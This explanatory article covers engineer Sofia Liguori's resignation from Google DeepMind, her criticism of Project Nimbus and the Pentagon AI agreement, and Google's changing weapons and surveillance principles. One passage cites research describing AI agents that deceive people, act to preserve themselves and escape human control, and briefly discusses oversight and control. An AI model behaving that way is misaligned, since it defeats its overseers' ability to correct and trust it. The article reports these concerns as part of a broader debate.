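# Sofia Liguori's public criticism of Google's military AI contracts

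## Who is Sofia Liguori, and why did she leave Google DeepMind?

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in London on 20 October 2026 in protest at Google's work for the US and Israeli militaries. Her contract barred her from criticising the company, but she began giving interviews at once. In *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), an Ette Media podcast interview released on 9 November, she said the public was unaware of what she called Google's complicity.

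Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research division, is based in London and develops Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot. Demis Hassabis was its CEO until August 2026, when he became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Sundar Pichai heads both Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Another division, Google Cloud, handles most sales of AI to governments. It rents out computing power, data storage and AI services, and its customers include the Pentagon, the US defence department. A researcher in London can therefore spend years improving a model without meeting any of the officials who use it, and may know only what the press has reported about their contract.

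Liguori objects to two contracts in particular. Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth about $1.2 billion, commits Google and Amazon to supplying cloud services to the Israeli state. The second, reported in late April 2026, lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for classified work and for "any lawful government purpose".

Saying so was risky because her employment contract contained a non-disparagement clause, which forbade her to speak ill of the company for the rest of her life, even truthfully. Critics call it a gag clause. Some reports call it an NDA, which is a little misleading because a non-disclosure agreement protects secrets, while this clause also covered opinions and public facts.

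### Her career and her work

Liguori is Italian, lives in south London and was 32 when she resigned. Her background is in theoretical physics and in reinforcement learning for video games, according to Breese (2026), whose *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* is the fullest account of her life so far. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to raise a score. DeepMind became known for this method, especially through AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, so her move there from video games was a natural one.

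Liguori joined Google DeepMind in May 2023. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that it was "a dream company", a place for research where an engineer could sit near working scientists as well as programmers. She says she never set out to work on the most advanced AI models and knew "nothing" about Project Nimbus when she arrived. There is only her word for that, but a physicist from the games industry could easily have missed the contract, which had been public for two years, and the press coverage of the AI tools that came with it.

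Google DeepMind assigned Liguori to its Impact Accelerator, a team that looks for beneficial uses of AI, with a focus on sustainability. A job advertisement for the team lists pathogen detection, hardier crops and faster development of medical countermeasures. Liguori worked on optimal power flow, the problem of deciding how much electricity each power station should generate to meet demand without overloading any line, while wasting as little energy as possible. Grid operators have to solve this problem repeatedly as demand changes, and a better method could save energy and reduce carbon emissions.

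None of this had anything to do with military sales. Liguori has said that this was part of what came to trouble her, and she now describes her old job as "building the nice face of the devil". Breese and Ette Media both call her a whistleblower, a word that usually suggests someone who has seen hidden wrongdoing firsthand. She saw firsthand how Google DeepMind treated staff who objected to the contracts, but she did not see the contracts that way in her job, and for their contents she depends largely on journalists and leaked documents, as outsiders do.

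### Eight months of protest inside the company

The war in Gaza began five months after Liguori joined. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people; Israeli military officials have since put the number killed in Gaza at 70,000. In April 2024, TIME revealed that Google had a direct contract with the Israeli military under Project Nimbus. The following month, some of her colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote a letter about their worries over military customers.

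Liguori says her own concern grew while she was on maternity leave with her first child. She told Breese that at home she "watched a live-streamed genocide for a year", knowing that her company was complicit. (Israel rejects the charge of genocide.) Nobody else can confirm what she thought during those months, but a letter she wrote soon afterwards is consistent with her account.

She returned to work in August 2025, and Breese dates her activism to her first day back. Soon afterward, she sent the letter to her immediate colleagues. "This team is full of mothers," she wrote, and she described what it was like to have a first child while children in Gaza starved and snipers aimed at them. She asked how the team could do "AI for good" and not even talk about Project Nimbus, and she urged her colleagues to take action. The letter is the best-documented step of her campaign inside the company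 because openDemocracy, for which Breese also reports, has seen it.

Liguori says she then asked to discuss Project Nimbus in a team meeting and that a senior manager turned her down. After that, she began posting links to news articles about the project in the company's internal channels. She says posts were removed if the linked article contained the word "genocide", on the ground that they broke internal policies against "aggressive language". Breese reports the refusal and the deletions on Liguori's account alone. Google's message logs could probably show whether the posts were deleted, if the company released them.

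Even if Liguori's account is right in every detail, the deletions were narrower than a ban on discussing Project Nimbus. Her account implies that articles about the project stayed up if they didn't contain the offending word, and she says the company objected to the language rather than the topic. A manager might have defended such a rule as a way to keep the workplace calm. The refused meeting is harder to defend that way, because Liguori was asking for the kind of orderly discussion that a rule about language is supposed to protect. Without the manager's account, it is unclear whether the manager objected to the topic, the setting or Liguori herself.

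In October 2025, two months after Liguori returned, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published leaked documents about Project Nimbus. The documents described an arrangement for secretly alerting Israel if a foreign authority ordered the companies to hand over Israel's data. Ette Media reports that Liguori repeatedly tried and failed to hold executives to account and open a dialogue with them, but it gives no names or dates, so it is unclear how senior those executives were.

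Her earliest known criticism in the press dates from spring 2026, when Google still employed her. She told Bloomberg that management had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership, "But it's all left very broad." *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) quotes the remark second-hand. The criticism was mild, but she made it under her own name half a year before she left, when she had both her job and the clause to worry about.

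By then she had also signed a letter in which more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed the Pentagon agreement on Monday 27 April, within hours of the letter becoming public.

### Withdrawal, resignation and interviews

Biddle reports that Liguori stopped working the day after the news of the agreement, so her absence began on 28 or 29 April. She stayed away on a mixture of sick leave and holiday, in what Biddle calls "a personal sick-out", and remained an employee for almost six more months. Her campaign inside the company had lasted about eight months, from August 2025 to April 2026.

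Liguori told Breese that she had put off resigning because she saw value in fighting from the inside, but that the mental toll became too great. She eventually reached "a level of disgust with my company" that she could not reconcile with working there. No document could confirm these statements about her state of mind, though her absence from work is at least consistent with them. Other employees resigned sooner. Axios noted that by early August several had already said publicly that they had resigned over the Pentagon agreement.

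She formally resigned on 20 October in a letter that she sent to colleagues and published on her own website. In it, she urged them to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed the technology they were building would do society more good than harm.

Reports differ slightly on why she left. Biddle's headline gives the Pentagon contract as the cause, while Breese's is about Gaza. The dates suggest that both are right. Project Nimbus turned her against the company, and everything she is known to have done there in 2025 concerned it. The Pentagon agreement came later and made her unwilling to keep working there. If Google had turned the Pentagon down, she might well have stayed longer and kept protesting about Israel, since she had already done so for eight months. In her resignation letter, she also rejects the race to build general-purpose AI in present conditions, an objection that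 would remain even if Google dropped both customers.

Biddle also contrasts her with the other AI researchers who resigned in 2026, many of whom feared that future systems might turn against humanity. Liguori complained about what Google's customers could do with the systems it already sells, and about people who were already dying.

Biddle's interview appeared on 21 October, the day after she resigned, and drew on several conversations by phone and text. Three days later the Italian daily Il Fatto Quotidiano published Tundo's interview, *Sofia Liguori, la fisica italiana che ha lasciato Google* (2026), in which she added the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to the list of Google partners she objected to. Breese's profile followed on 6 November and the Ette Media podcast on 9 November. On 30 November the newspaper Corriere della Sera ran a piece in which she said that AI "dehumanises people".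 The news aggregator Zazoom repeated the quote in *Sofia Liguori che ha lasciato Google Deepmind* (2026).

Liguori took a risk by giving the first of these interviews. She told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to dismiss her, but that the prospect of a lawsuit was "different". Alphabet is worth around $3.5 trillion, and she was a new parent without a job. The risk fell in the first week of November, when a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. Ette Media interviewed her some days before that announcement and published the interview some days after. She was therefore still defying the clause when she spoke, but Google had promised not to use it against her by the time the interview came out.

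Google's other replies concern its contracts, not Liguori, and do not address her account of the meeting and the deleted posts. A spokesperson told TIME that Google's work for Israel was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", and the company told Business Insider that the Pentagon agreement was an amendment to an existing contract.

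## What did she tell Ette Media, and how strong are her arguments?

Ette Media is a small, independent Australian outlet that makes podcasts and a newsletter. Its co-founder Antoinette Lattouf interviewed Liguori for a series called *They Used To Be…*. In 2025 an Australian court found that the national broadcaster, the ABC, had unlawfully sacked Lattouf after she shared a post about the war in Gaza. Ette Media's article about the interview is friendly to Liguori and includes no reply from Google.

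Liguori told Lattouf that Google had received warnings about Project Nimbus before it signed. She said the company was now handing over its technology without restrictions or safeguards and giving up any power to monitor its use. She described her old team's work as "ethics washing" and even said that "no good technology can be developed from the inside of these companies". She also encouraged other employees to speak out, saying they can do more than they imagine.

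Her resignation letter, *Stay Human* (Liguori, 2026), had made much of this case more carefully three weeks earlier. In it, she argues that Google tried out a way of doing business in Israel and then accepted it as the standard in the Pentagon agreement. She also objects to Google's dealings with the US immigration and border agencies. Much of the letter is about her colleagues, most of whom, she says, agreed with her in principle and did nothing. She goes through the excuses she had heard: my project is unrelated, the technology also does good, I only make it run fast, someone else would do it anyway. She told Biddle that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people, or on technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

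Evidence can settle only some of Liguori's claims. Later sections check whether Google received warnings about Project Nimbus, whether its contracts restrict what customers do and whether it can monitor them. These are questions of fact, as is whether the public knows. Her views that employees do wrong when they ignore what other divisions sell and that AI should not choose targets even if it never made a mistake are moral judgements. Her remark about the brutality of war and her claim that AI will do society more harm than good are predictions. "Complicit" is the hardest word to classify because it combines claims about what Google did and knew with a moral judgement of both.

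### Is Google complicit?

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits, which is a weaker charge than causing the wrong. If Israeli forces unlawfully killed people in Gaza, the soldiers and commanders caused those deaths. Google would have caused them only if its own staff had chosen the targets, or perhaps if the attacks could not have happened without its services. Liguori alleges neither, and Israel had other suppliers, including Amazon under the same contract.

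She is better understood as saying that Google knowingly contributed to wrongdoing. This requires that Google's services reached the wrongdoers and helped them, and that Google knew enough that it should have stopped. The claim can hold even if Israel could have bought the same help elsewhere, just as a getaway driver is guilty even if another driver was available. Liguori is therefore right to dismiss "if not us, someone else" as an excuse.

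The main difficulty with a cloud supplier is showing that its service contributed to a crime. Storing a tax office's records contributes nothing to an air strike, but running face recognition for an army might contribute a good deal, and one contract can cover both. Google denies doing sensitive military work for Israel, but Breese cites leaked training materials from 2022 indicating that Google's AI tools, including face detection and object tracking, were available to Israel's defence ministry. Evidence that the ministry had access to these tools is weaker than evidence that it used them, and weaker still than evidence that it used them in a particular crime.

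Knowledge is easier to show, at least in part. By 2024 Google knew who its customer was and what critics accused that customer of, because its own employees kept telling it. It can still say it didn't know what the customer ran on its servers. Liguori calls this ignorance "convenient", since executives who sign away the right to look can later say they did not see. This is a good answer, though a defender of Google could reply that no government lets a vendor watch its secret work, and that the makers of trucks and word processors don't monitor their customers either. But a supplier that cannot check afterwards has more reason to check the customer and the terms beforehand. Google says it does, and a spokesperson in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of interviews by the BBC, says that public-sector contracts go through a consistent review, which covers Google's acceptable use policy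 and its AI Principles, the company's published rules for its use of AI. The spokesperson describes the procedure but not what the review of Project Nimbus concluded.

The legal standard for aiding and abetting is stricter than the standard for moral complicity, and how much stricter depends on the court. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only that the help have a substantial effect and that the helper know it assisted the crime. A company selling cloud services for profit probably wouldn't meet the first test, but might meet the second. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so any defendants there would be executives, not Google itself.

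Project Nimbus falls somewhere between two earlier cases. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied the poison gas Zyklon B to Auschwitz, on the basis that he knew the SS was using it to kill people. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case in which Google was also a defendant, the US Supreme Court held unanimously that social media companies had not aided and abetted a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use services open to everyone. Unlike with Islamic State, Google negotiated with its Nimbus customer and took its money. But cloud computing has countless lawful uses, and a prosecutor would have to tie a particular service to a particular crime. The charge of knowing contribution is therefore a serious moral argument with gaps in its evidence, and the legal charge remains unproven.

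The Hamburg court also tried Joachim Drosihn, a technician at Tesch's firm, and acquitted him. The judge advocate had advised that even if Drosihn knew about the killings, he was not guilty unless he could have influenced or prevented the supply of gas. Liguori, an engineer who worked on electricity grids, had no such power over Project Nimbus, and her work did not directly contribute to it. She says the sustainability team gave Google a good reputation, which made the rest of its business easier. This argument has some merit, but if helping a company's reputation is enough to make someone complicit, then most people who work for any large company are complicit in everything it does, which makes the term too broad to be of much use.

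Her letter also contains a better argument, which doesn't depend on guilt. "It is within my scope of action," she wrote. "It is within yours." Employees can put pressure on management in a way outsiders can't, because management needs their work and they can refuse to do it. On this view, the colleagues who stayed silent did not help to bomb Gaza, but they passed up a chance to object. How much that matters depends partly on whether objecting would have achieved anything.

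### Who "officially recognized" Google as complicit?

In her 2025 letter to her team, quoted by Breese, Liguori called Google a company "officially recognized and listed [as] complicit" in genocide. She was probably referring to *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (Albanese, 2025), a report to the UN Human Rights Council by Francesca Albanese, the UN's Special Rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories. The report is dated 30 June 2025, only weeks before Liguori returned to work. According to *UN Special Rapporteur denounces Israel's 'genocide economy'* (changingtimes), it identifies 48 companies along with their parents and subsidiaries, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and says that Israel's defence ministry largely paid for Project Nimbus.

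Albanese calls on companies to end relationships "directly linked, contributing to, and causing" violations of human rights. These terms have separate meanings in the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), where they originate. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop and help to repair it. A company whose services are only linked to the harm through a customer should use its influence to reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. What Google should do therefore depends on which of the three terms applies to it, and its place on the list does not establish which one does.

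The list also lacks the authority that "officially recognized" suggests. The Human Rights Council appoints special rapporteurs as independent experts, who receive no UN salary and reach their own conclusions. Albanese discussed the report with the Council's members on 3 July 2025 (Rodríguez Santillán, 2025, *HRC59*), but that did not make it a decision of the Council. No court tested the evidence, and the listing carries no penalty. News coverage made this easy to miss. Novara Media's headline, *UN Calls Out Google and Amazon for Abetting Gaza Genocide*, attributes one expert's conclusions to the whole organisation. The UN human rights office keeps an official database of companies, but it covers business with Israeli settlements, not the war in Gaza.

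Israel's mission in Geneva rejected the report as legally groundless and defamatory, and the United States imposed sanctions on Albanese days after she presented it. The best-known response from Google came from its co-founder Sergey Brin, who, according to The Washington Post, told colleagues on an internal forum that the UN was "transparently antisemitic" on these matters and that using the word "genocide" about Gaza offended many Jewish people. His remark was personal and didn't address the report's claims about Project Nimbus.

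Albanese's critics are right that a charge of complicity in genocide fails if there was no genocide, and both she and Liguori treat the genocide as settled fact. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide, which Israel denies. Liguori could avoid this dispute by accusing Google of contributing to war crimes, a less grave charge that is easier to prove because it doesn't require an intention to destroy a group.

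### Is the public unaware?

Ette Media put this claim in its headline, but its article cites no survey to support it. The claim could mean several things, but the existence of the contracts is no secret. Newspapers on several continents have covered Project Nimbus. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced that Google was among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that Google DeepMind staff wanted a union to regain some influence over such deals.

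The terms are less well known, and the public has learned them mostly from leaks and from people who described them to reporters. How customers use the technology is largely hidden. Liguori explains in her letter that classified AI runs on separate government networks, often with no internet connection, and that only people with security clearance may use them. The supplier therefore sees little or nothing of what these users ask the model or what it answers. The public is certainly unaware of these uses, but so are most of Google's employees, including Liguori.

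Liguori's claim is plausible but untested. News coverage doesn't show that people noticed. Most people don't follow government procurement, and someone who uses Gemini to plan a holiday may well not know that the Pentagon uses it too. But no known poll has asked people whether they have heard of Project Nimbus or the Pentagon agreement. Polls on military AI tend to measure opinion instead. For instance, a poll Ipsos published in 2021 found that 61% of people across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. A person can oppose such weapons without knowing who supplies their software.

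A pollster could test this cheaply by showing people a list of companies and asking which of them sell AI to the US or Israeli military. The list could include one or two invented contracts to identify people who say yes to everything. But no poll could show that the public is unaware of Google's *complicity*, because calling the contracts complicity presupposes that they are wrong, which is disputed. People might know about the contracts and not think they are wrong.

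Either way, her reason for speaking still holds. According to 王, she told the BBC that she thought it important for these things to be known and that talking about facts was not criticism. Most of the facts she has given about the contracts had already been published, so she mainly added the attention that comes from an insider giving up her job.

### Is AI that works as designed the greater danger?

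Liguori told Ette Media that the greatest danger is AI that does exactly what its makers intended, not necessarily AI that fails or escapes human oversight. In her letter, she argues that discussing only military AI's mistakes implies that using it to choose targets would be fine if it made none. As a result, she writes, "we end up treating the error as the problem, rather than the standard."

She illustrates this with two examples. One is a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, which she regards as proof that AI is unreliable. The other is "Where's Daddy?", an Israeli system that +972 and Local Call revealed in 2024. They reported that it tracked men whom the army had marked as militants and alerted officers when the men came home, where the army then bombed them, often with their families. The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants and that its systems are merely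 tools for analysts. Liguori says the system's purpose was to wipe out whole families. The reporting supports a slightly different claim, that its purpose was to find men at home and that officers accepted the deaths of their families. This distinction makes no difference to the families, and it does not weaken her argument, because such a system could work perfectly and still kill children. She does not claim that Google built it.

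Liguori is right that accuracy is not enough, because a machine can only be accurate by a standard that someone has set. If a commander decides that it is acceptable to kill fifteen civilians in order to kill one junior militant, better software will carry out that policy more efficiently. Defenders of military AI would say that accuracy still matters morally in itself, since tired and frightened soldiers kill civilians by mistake, and software that told fighters from bystanders more reliably would save lives. They may be right, and Liguori has not shown that every accurate military system is wrong. An air defence system that shoots down missiles aimed at a city also works as designed, and it protects the people living there.

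She also doubts that human supervision will prevent such harm. She told Tundo that the speed of these systems and the volume of data make human review a formality. An officer who has seconds to approve each of several hundred recommendations formally supervises the system but usually approves whatever it suggests. This worry doesn't fit neatly on either side of her contrast, because the machine may be working as designed while the people who are supposed to control it have stopped doing so.

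Many AI researchers have a different fear, that people will lose control of AI. Bengio's *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) describes AI agents that deceive people, act to preserve themselves and escape human control. Google DeepMind takes the possibility seriously. In April 2025 it published a long paper on the safety of AI as capable as people. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) summed up the paper as a warning not to put off working out how to keep such systems under control. Liguori writes in her letter that the question of losing control "*is* relevant", but she objects to people discussing it in isolation. Democracy Now!'s *Meet AI Engineer Who Resigned from DeepMind* (2026) quotes her as saying that talk of agents "going rogue" shifts attention from the human choice to build AI into military and surveillance systems "without red lines".

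Google DeepMind's paper gives her some unintended support. It covers misuse and loss of control, but defines misuse as a person using the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent. Under that definition, a customer that does what its contract allows is not misusing the AI, even if many people die. The harms that trouble Liguori most can therefore fall outside an otherwise broad safety plan.

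Liguori doesn't offer enough, though, to show that military AI is "the greatest danger." Someone who sees even a small chance of AI escaping control and killing everyone could accept all she says about Gaza and still consider extinction the greater danger, because no later generation could put it right. Liguori could reply that the deaths she is talking about have already happened, while extinction is conjecture. That is a reason to act on military AI now, but it doesn't show that extinction is the smaller danger.

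The two concerns that Biddle contrasts compete less in practice than they appear to in headlines, and other researchers left Google DeepMind with both in mind. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned earlier in October, told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for both military deployment and the safe development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he fought the Pentagon agreement from inside the company before he left. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting that May, also gives both the spread of autonomous agents and the growth of misuse as reasons for updating its research agenda.

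The remedies for misuse and for misbehaving models also overlap. Kirsch said that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon uses its AI and to have no right to veto those uses. A supplier in that position can't tell whether a customer is abusing its model or whether the model is misbehaving. Anyone worried about either problem should want someone independent to be able to check how the model is used and how it behaves.

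They diverge when the goal is control itself. Better methods for making AI obey would reassure people who fear rogue agents, but they would also make AI more useful to an army, including one that commits crimes. Liguori argues more generally in her letter that even guaranteed control would not make it acceptable to force AI into every part of society. Safety researchers who work only on obedience have no ready answer to that, since whoever gives the orders can use their methods.

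### Would AI deployed now be a "net evil"?

The letter's most sweeping claim is that a race to deploy agentic AI in society as it is now "will definitely be a net evil". Agentic AI means systems that carry out long tasks on their own instead of just answering questions. She argues that technology is not neutral, so one must judge it together with its setting and its owners. Today, she says, a few very rich companies own AI and regulation hardly restrains them. She expects AI to increase inequality, surveillance, war, misinformation and authoritarian rule, and to disrupt jobs and education. She says the benefits that companies advertise, such as cleaner grids and less waste, belong to what she calls a fantasy world.

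Her starting point is sound, but her conclusion doesn't fully follow from it. If the setting determines whether a technology does good, the same model may do good in a hospital and harm in an army's targeting office, which suggests permitting the first use and forbidding the second. To condemn deployment as a whole, she must also claim that the good uses can't be separated from the bad ones, perhaps because every sale enriches the same few companies and adds to their power. The letter contains hints of this claim but no argument for it.

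Some people with very different careers share her expectations. In City AM's *Ex-Deepmind executive adds to wave of stark AI warnings*, the former executive Dex Hunter-Torricke foresees soaring profits and a shrinking share of income for workers, with a small elite pulling away from everyone else by the middle of the century. However, his view is also a forecast, and it may rest on the same assumptions as hers. Economists could check her forecast over the years against wages and labour's share of national income. If those held up where AI had spread furthest, that part of her case would weaken. Strong regulation would also weaken it by changing the conditions on which her prediction depends.

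Large, widely shared benefits would also count against her, and her own workplace, Google DeepMind, has produced an example. It built AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and gave the predictions away to biologists. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it in 2024. AlphaFold is hard to reconcile with her remark to Ette Media that no good technology can come from inside such companies. It is weaker evidence against the letter, which objects to general-purpose AI, because AlphaFold does one job and cannot plan a military operation. An AI agent that delivered comparable benefits would be a better counterexample.

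Even then, someone would have to weigh cures and cheaper electricity against surveillance and war over a stated period, and compare the result with a slower or more selective introduction of AI. Liguori states no period and makes no such comparison. Her reasons support a warning that deployment could well do more harm than good under present conditions, but they don't justify the word "definitely".

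## What had Google promised about weapons and surveillance?

When Liguori joined Google DeepMind in May 2023, Google's published rules still banned AI for weapons and for some kinds of surveillance. By the time she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, Google had deleted both bans. It had made several such promises since 2014, to different people and in different words, and whether it has broken them depends a good deal on the wording.

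### The condition of the 2014 sale

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, for $600 million in January 2014, according to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, on a condition of the sale: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes."

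Neither company has published the contract, and accounts of it differ. TIME reported that the promise covered military and surveillance purposes, while Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, wrote that it covered military and weapons purposes. The difference matters because a ban on surveillance would rule out helping a spy agency read intercepted messages, while a ban on weapons would not. When Perrigo told Hassabis that he had signed a contract against military use, Hassabis did not dispute it, so the contract very probably included a term of that kind.

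Hodson describes another document from the sale, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drew up. It gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) that DeepMind might build. TIME reports that an ethics board meant to govern the uses of DeepMind's technology met only once before Google replaced it with a company-wide policy. DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more independence in 2021. Google merged the lab with its other AI team, Google Brain, in 2023.

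Google Cloud now sells DeepMind's technology to armed forces as part of its ordinary products. There is no public record of Google cancelling the 2014 condition, which seems to have lapsed. This is not very surprising, since Google made the promise to a company it then owned, and outsiders had no obvious way to enforce it.

### Project Maven and the first AI Principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon pilot programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, used an internal blog to draw attention to Google's part in it. Many of her colleagues feared that the military would use the technology to choose people to kill, according to the AI Now Institute.

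The protesters wrote to Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and announce that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in April 2018. The total reached roughly 4,000, the figure The Next Web gave in 2026.

Google decided not to renew the contract. Days after it confirmed this in June, Pichai published the AI Principles, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported. They began with seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and ended with a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". In that list, Google ruled out designing or deploying AI for:

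- weapons, and anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people";
- gathering or using information "for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms";
- purposes that contravene widely accepted principles of international law and human rights;
- technology likely to cause "overall harm", although where there was a material risk of harm Google could still proceed if it believed "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks".

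The protesters had asked for more than Google promised. Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is unclear whether the weapons ban would even have stopped Project Maven. A defender of the programme could have argued that its principal purpose was to analyse video, while a protester could have argued that it directly facilitated air strikes. The surveillance ban was even vaguer because Google did not say which norms it meant.

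### The weapons pledge and the $10 billion contract

A separate pledge that summer covered fewer kinds of weapons but more ways of helping to make or use them. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promise not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and not to "support" such work either. Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) lists Google DeepMind as an organisational signatory and Hassabis as an individual one, but does not list Google itself.

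Conn's definition of autonomous weapons excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. It would also exclude software that recommends whom to kill, as long as an officer actually decides on each strike. The AI Principles could forbid that software, but they covered only what Google designed or deployed, while the pledge forbids even supporting someone else's autonomous weapon. The pledge has no end date and no means of enforcement.

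The AI Principles had their first public test in October 2018, when Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes Google's two reasons: it "couldn't be assured that [the contract] would align with our AI Principles", and parts of the work were beyond its government certifications.

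The second reason makes the first hard to judge. Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in getting security authorisations (Nix, 2018, *Google won't bid on $10 billion Pentagon cloud computing deal*), so it might well have lost anyway. It also said it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers (Android Central, *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*). Google may therefore have given up little by withdrawing. Still, the first reason is notable because Google treated its uncertainty about whether the Pentagon would misuse its cloud as a reason to stay out.

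As late as June 2024, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, according to meeting notes that TIME saw.

### What Google removed in February 2025

On 4 February 2025, about eight months after Ibrahim's assurance, Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Love, Solon and Alba confirmed the deletion from screenshots of the old page in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025). Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration two weeks earlier, as Fortune noted in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), but timing alone cannot establish a motive.

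Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*, which does not mention the deletion. It says Google is updating the principles "to focus on three core tenets": Bold Innovation, Responsible Development and Deployment, and Collaborative Progress, Together. These are too general to rule out any particular product. The working rule is a promise to stay consistent with international law and human rights and to assess "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks". Google will also consider whether a job needs custom-built technology or only widely available general-purpose tools.

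Much of this was also in the 2018 text, including the comparison of benefits with risks, the reference to international law and the distinction between custom and general-purpose work. Google removed the two entries that ruled out specific uses, weapons and surveillance, regardless of the benefits.

### How the two rules decide the same case

Suppose an army asks Google to build a system that searches drone footage and phone records for suspected militants and ranks them as targets. An officer will approve every strike.

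Under the 2018 rules, a reviewer has to ask whether the system's principal purpose is to cause or directly facilitate injury. It plainly is, so Google must refuse. The reviewer has no reason to look at any evidence from the army that the system would spare civilians, even if that evidence is excellent.

Under the 2025 rules, that evidence could decide the matter. Suppose the army now carries out 100 strikes a month and kills 20 bystanders. The system would halve bystander deaths per strike, but it would also find targets so quickly that the army could carry out 300 strikes a month. If it did, bystander deaths would rise from 20 to 30 a month. A reviewer would see a large benefit when judging by deaths per strike but a harm when judging by total deaths. The reviewer must also guess how many strikes the army will choose to carry out, relying largely on the army for the figures.

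The 2018 rules would still forbid the system if the army kept to 100 strikes, even though it would then save ten bystanders a month. Someone who thinks that Google's reviewers are competent, independent, and able to get accurate figures might reasonably prefer the newer rule. The argument for a ban is that those conditions are often not met, especially when the customer is powerful and its work is secret.

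Neither version makes clear how it applies to a general-purpose model like Gemini. The model's main purpose is not to injure anyone, although an army could adapt it to choose targets. Google might therefore have argued in 2018 that its rules allowed it to sell such a model to the Pentagon, but its caution over JEDI suggests that it read them more strictly at the time.

### Hassabis's case for defence work

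Hassabis explained the change to Axios about a week later, saying that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). In April he told Perrigo that the world had become much more dangerous and that "we need to work with governments". He also gave a commercial reason, saying that this work opened the way to regulated industries such as banking and health care.

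Democracies have to defend themselves, and if the companies with the best AI refuse to help, their armies will have to use something worse. That is a serious argument for defence work in general, but a weaker one for deleting the weapons ban. Hassabis's own examples of what Google should do were defence against cyberattacks and biological attacks, both of which the 2018 rules allowed. To justify dropping the ban, he needed an example of a weapon that Google ought to help build. He gave none, and he told Axios that he still didn't think "we should have lethal autonomous weapons", though some countries were building them.

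Hassabis also argued that AI had become a commodity. Anyone can download a capable open model and use it for anything, so a refusal by Google prevents less than it would have in 2018. This is partly true, but Hassabis conceded that the open models were not quite as good as the best proprietary ones. A military customer that pays for Gemini presumably does so because it wants the better model.

Hassabis also denied any fundamental change, telling Axios, "Our values and our intent has not changed," and Perrigo, "Nothing's changed about our principles." He said the fundamental principle had always been that the benefits must substantially outweigh the harms.

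Alex Turner, who resigned over the Pentagon agreement, replies that Hassabis himself had announced the changes and that "Both statements cannot be true." Turner has argued elsewhere that a promise to judge each case when it comes up isn't a principle, because no decision could break it.

Turner is right about the published text. In 2018 Google weighed benefits and harms only for projects that the list did not already forbid, so removing the list removed that limit. Google has since acknowledged some change, writing of the AI Principles that "we updated last year" (Google, 2026). Hassabis's statement is defensible only if "principles" means his general outlook rather than the document with that name. He may have meant that, but employees who had relied on the document could fairly feel misled.

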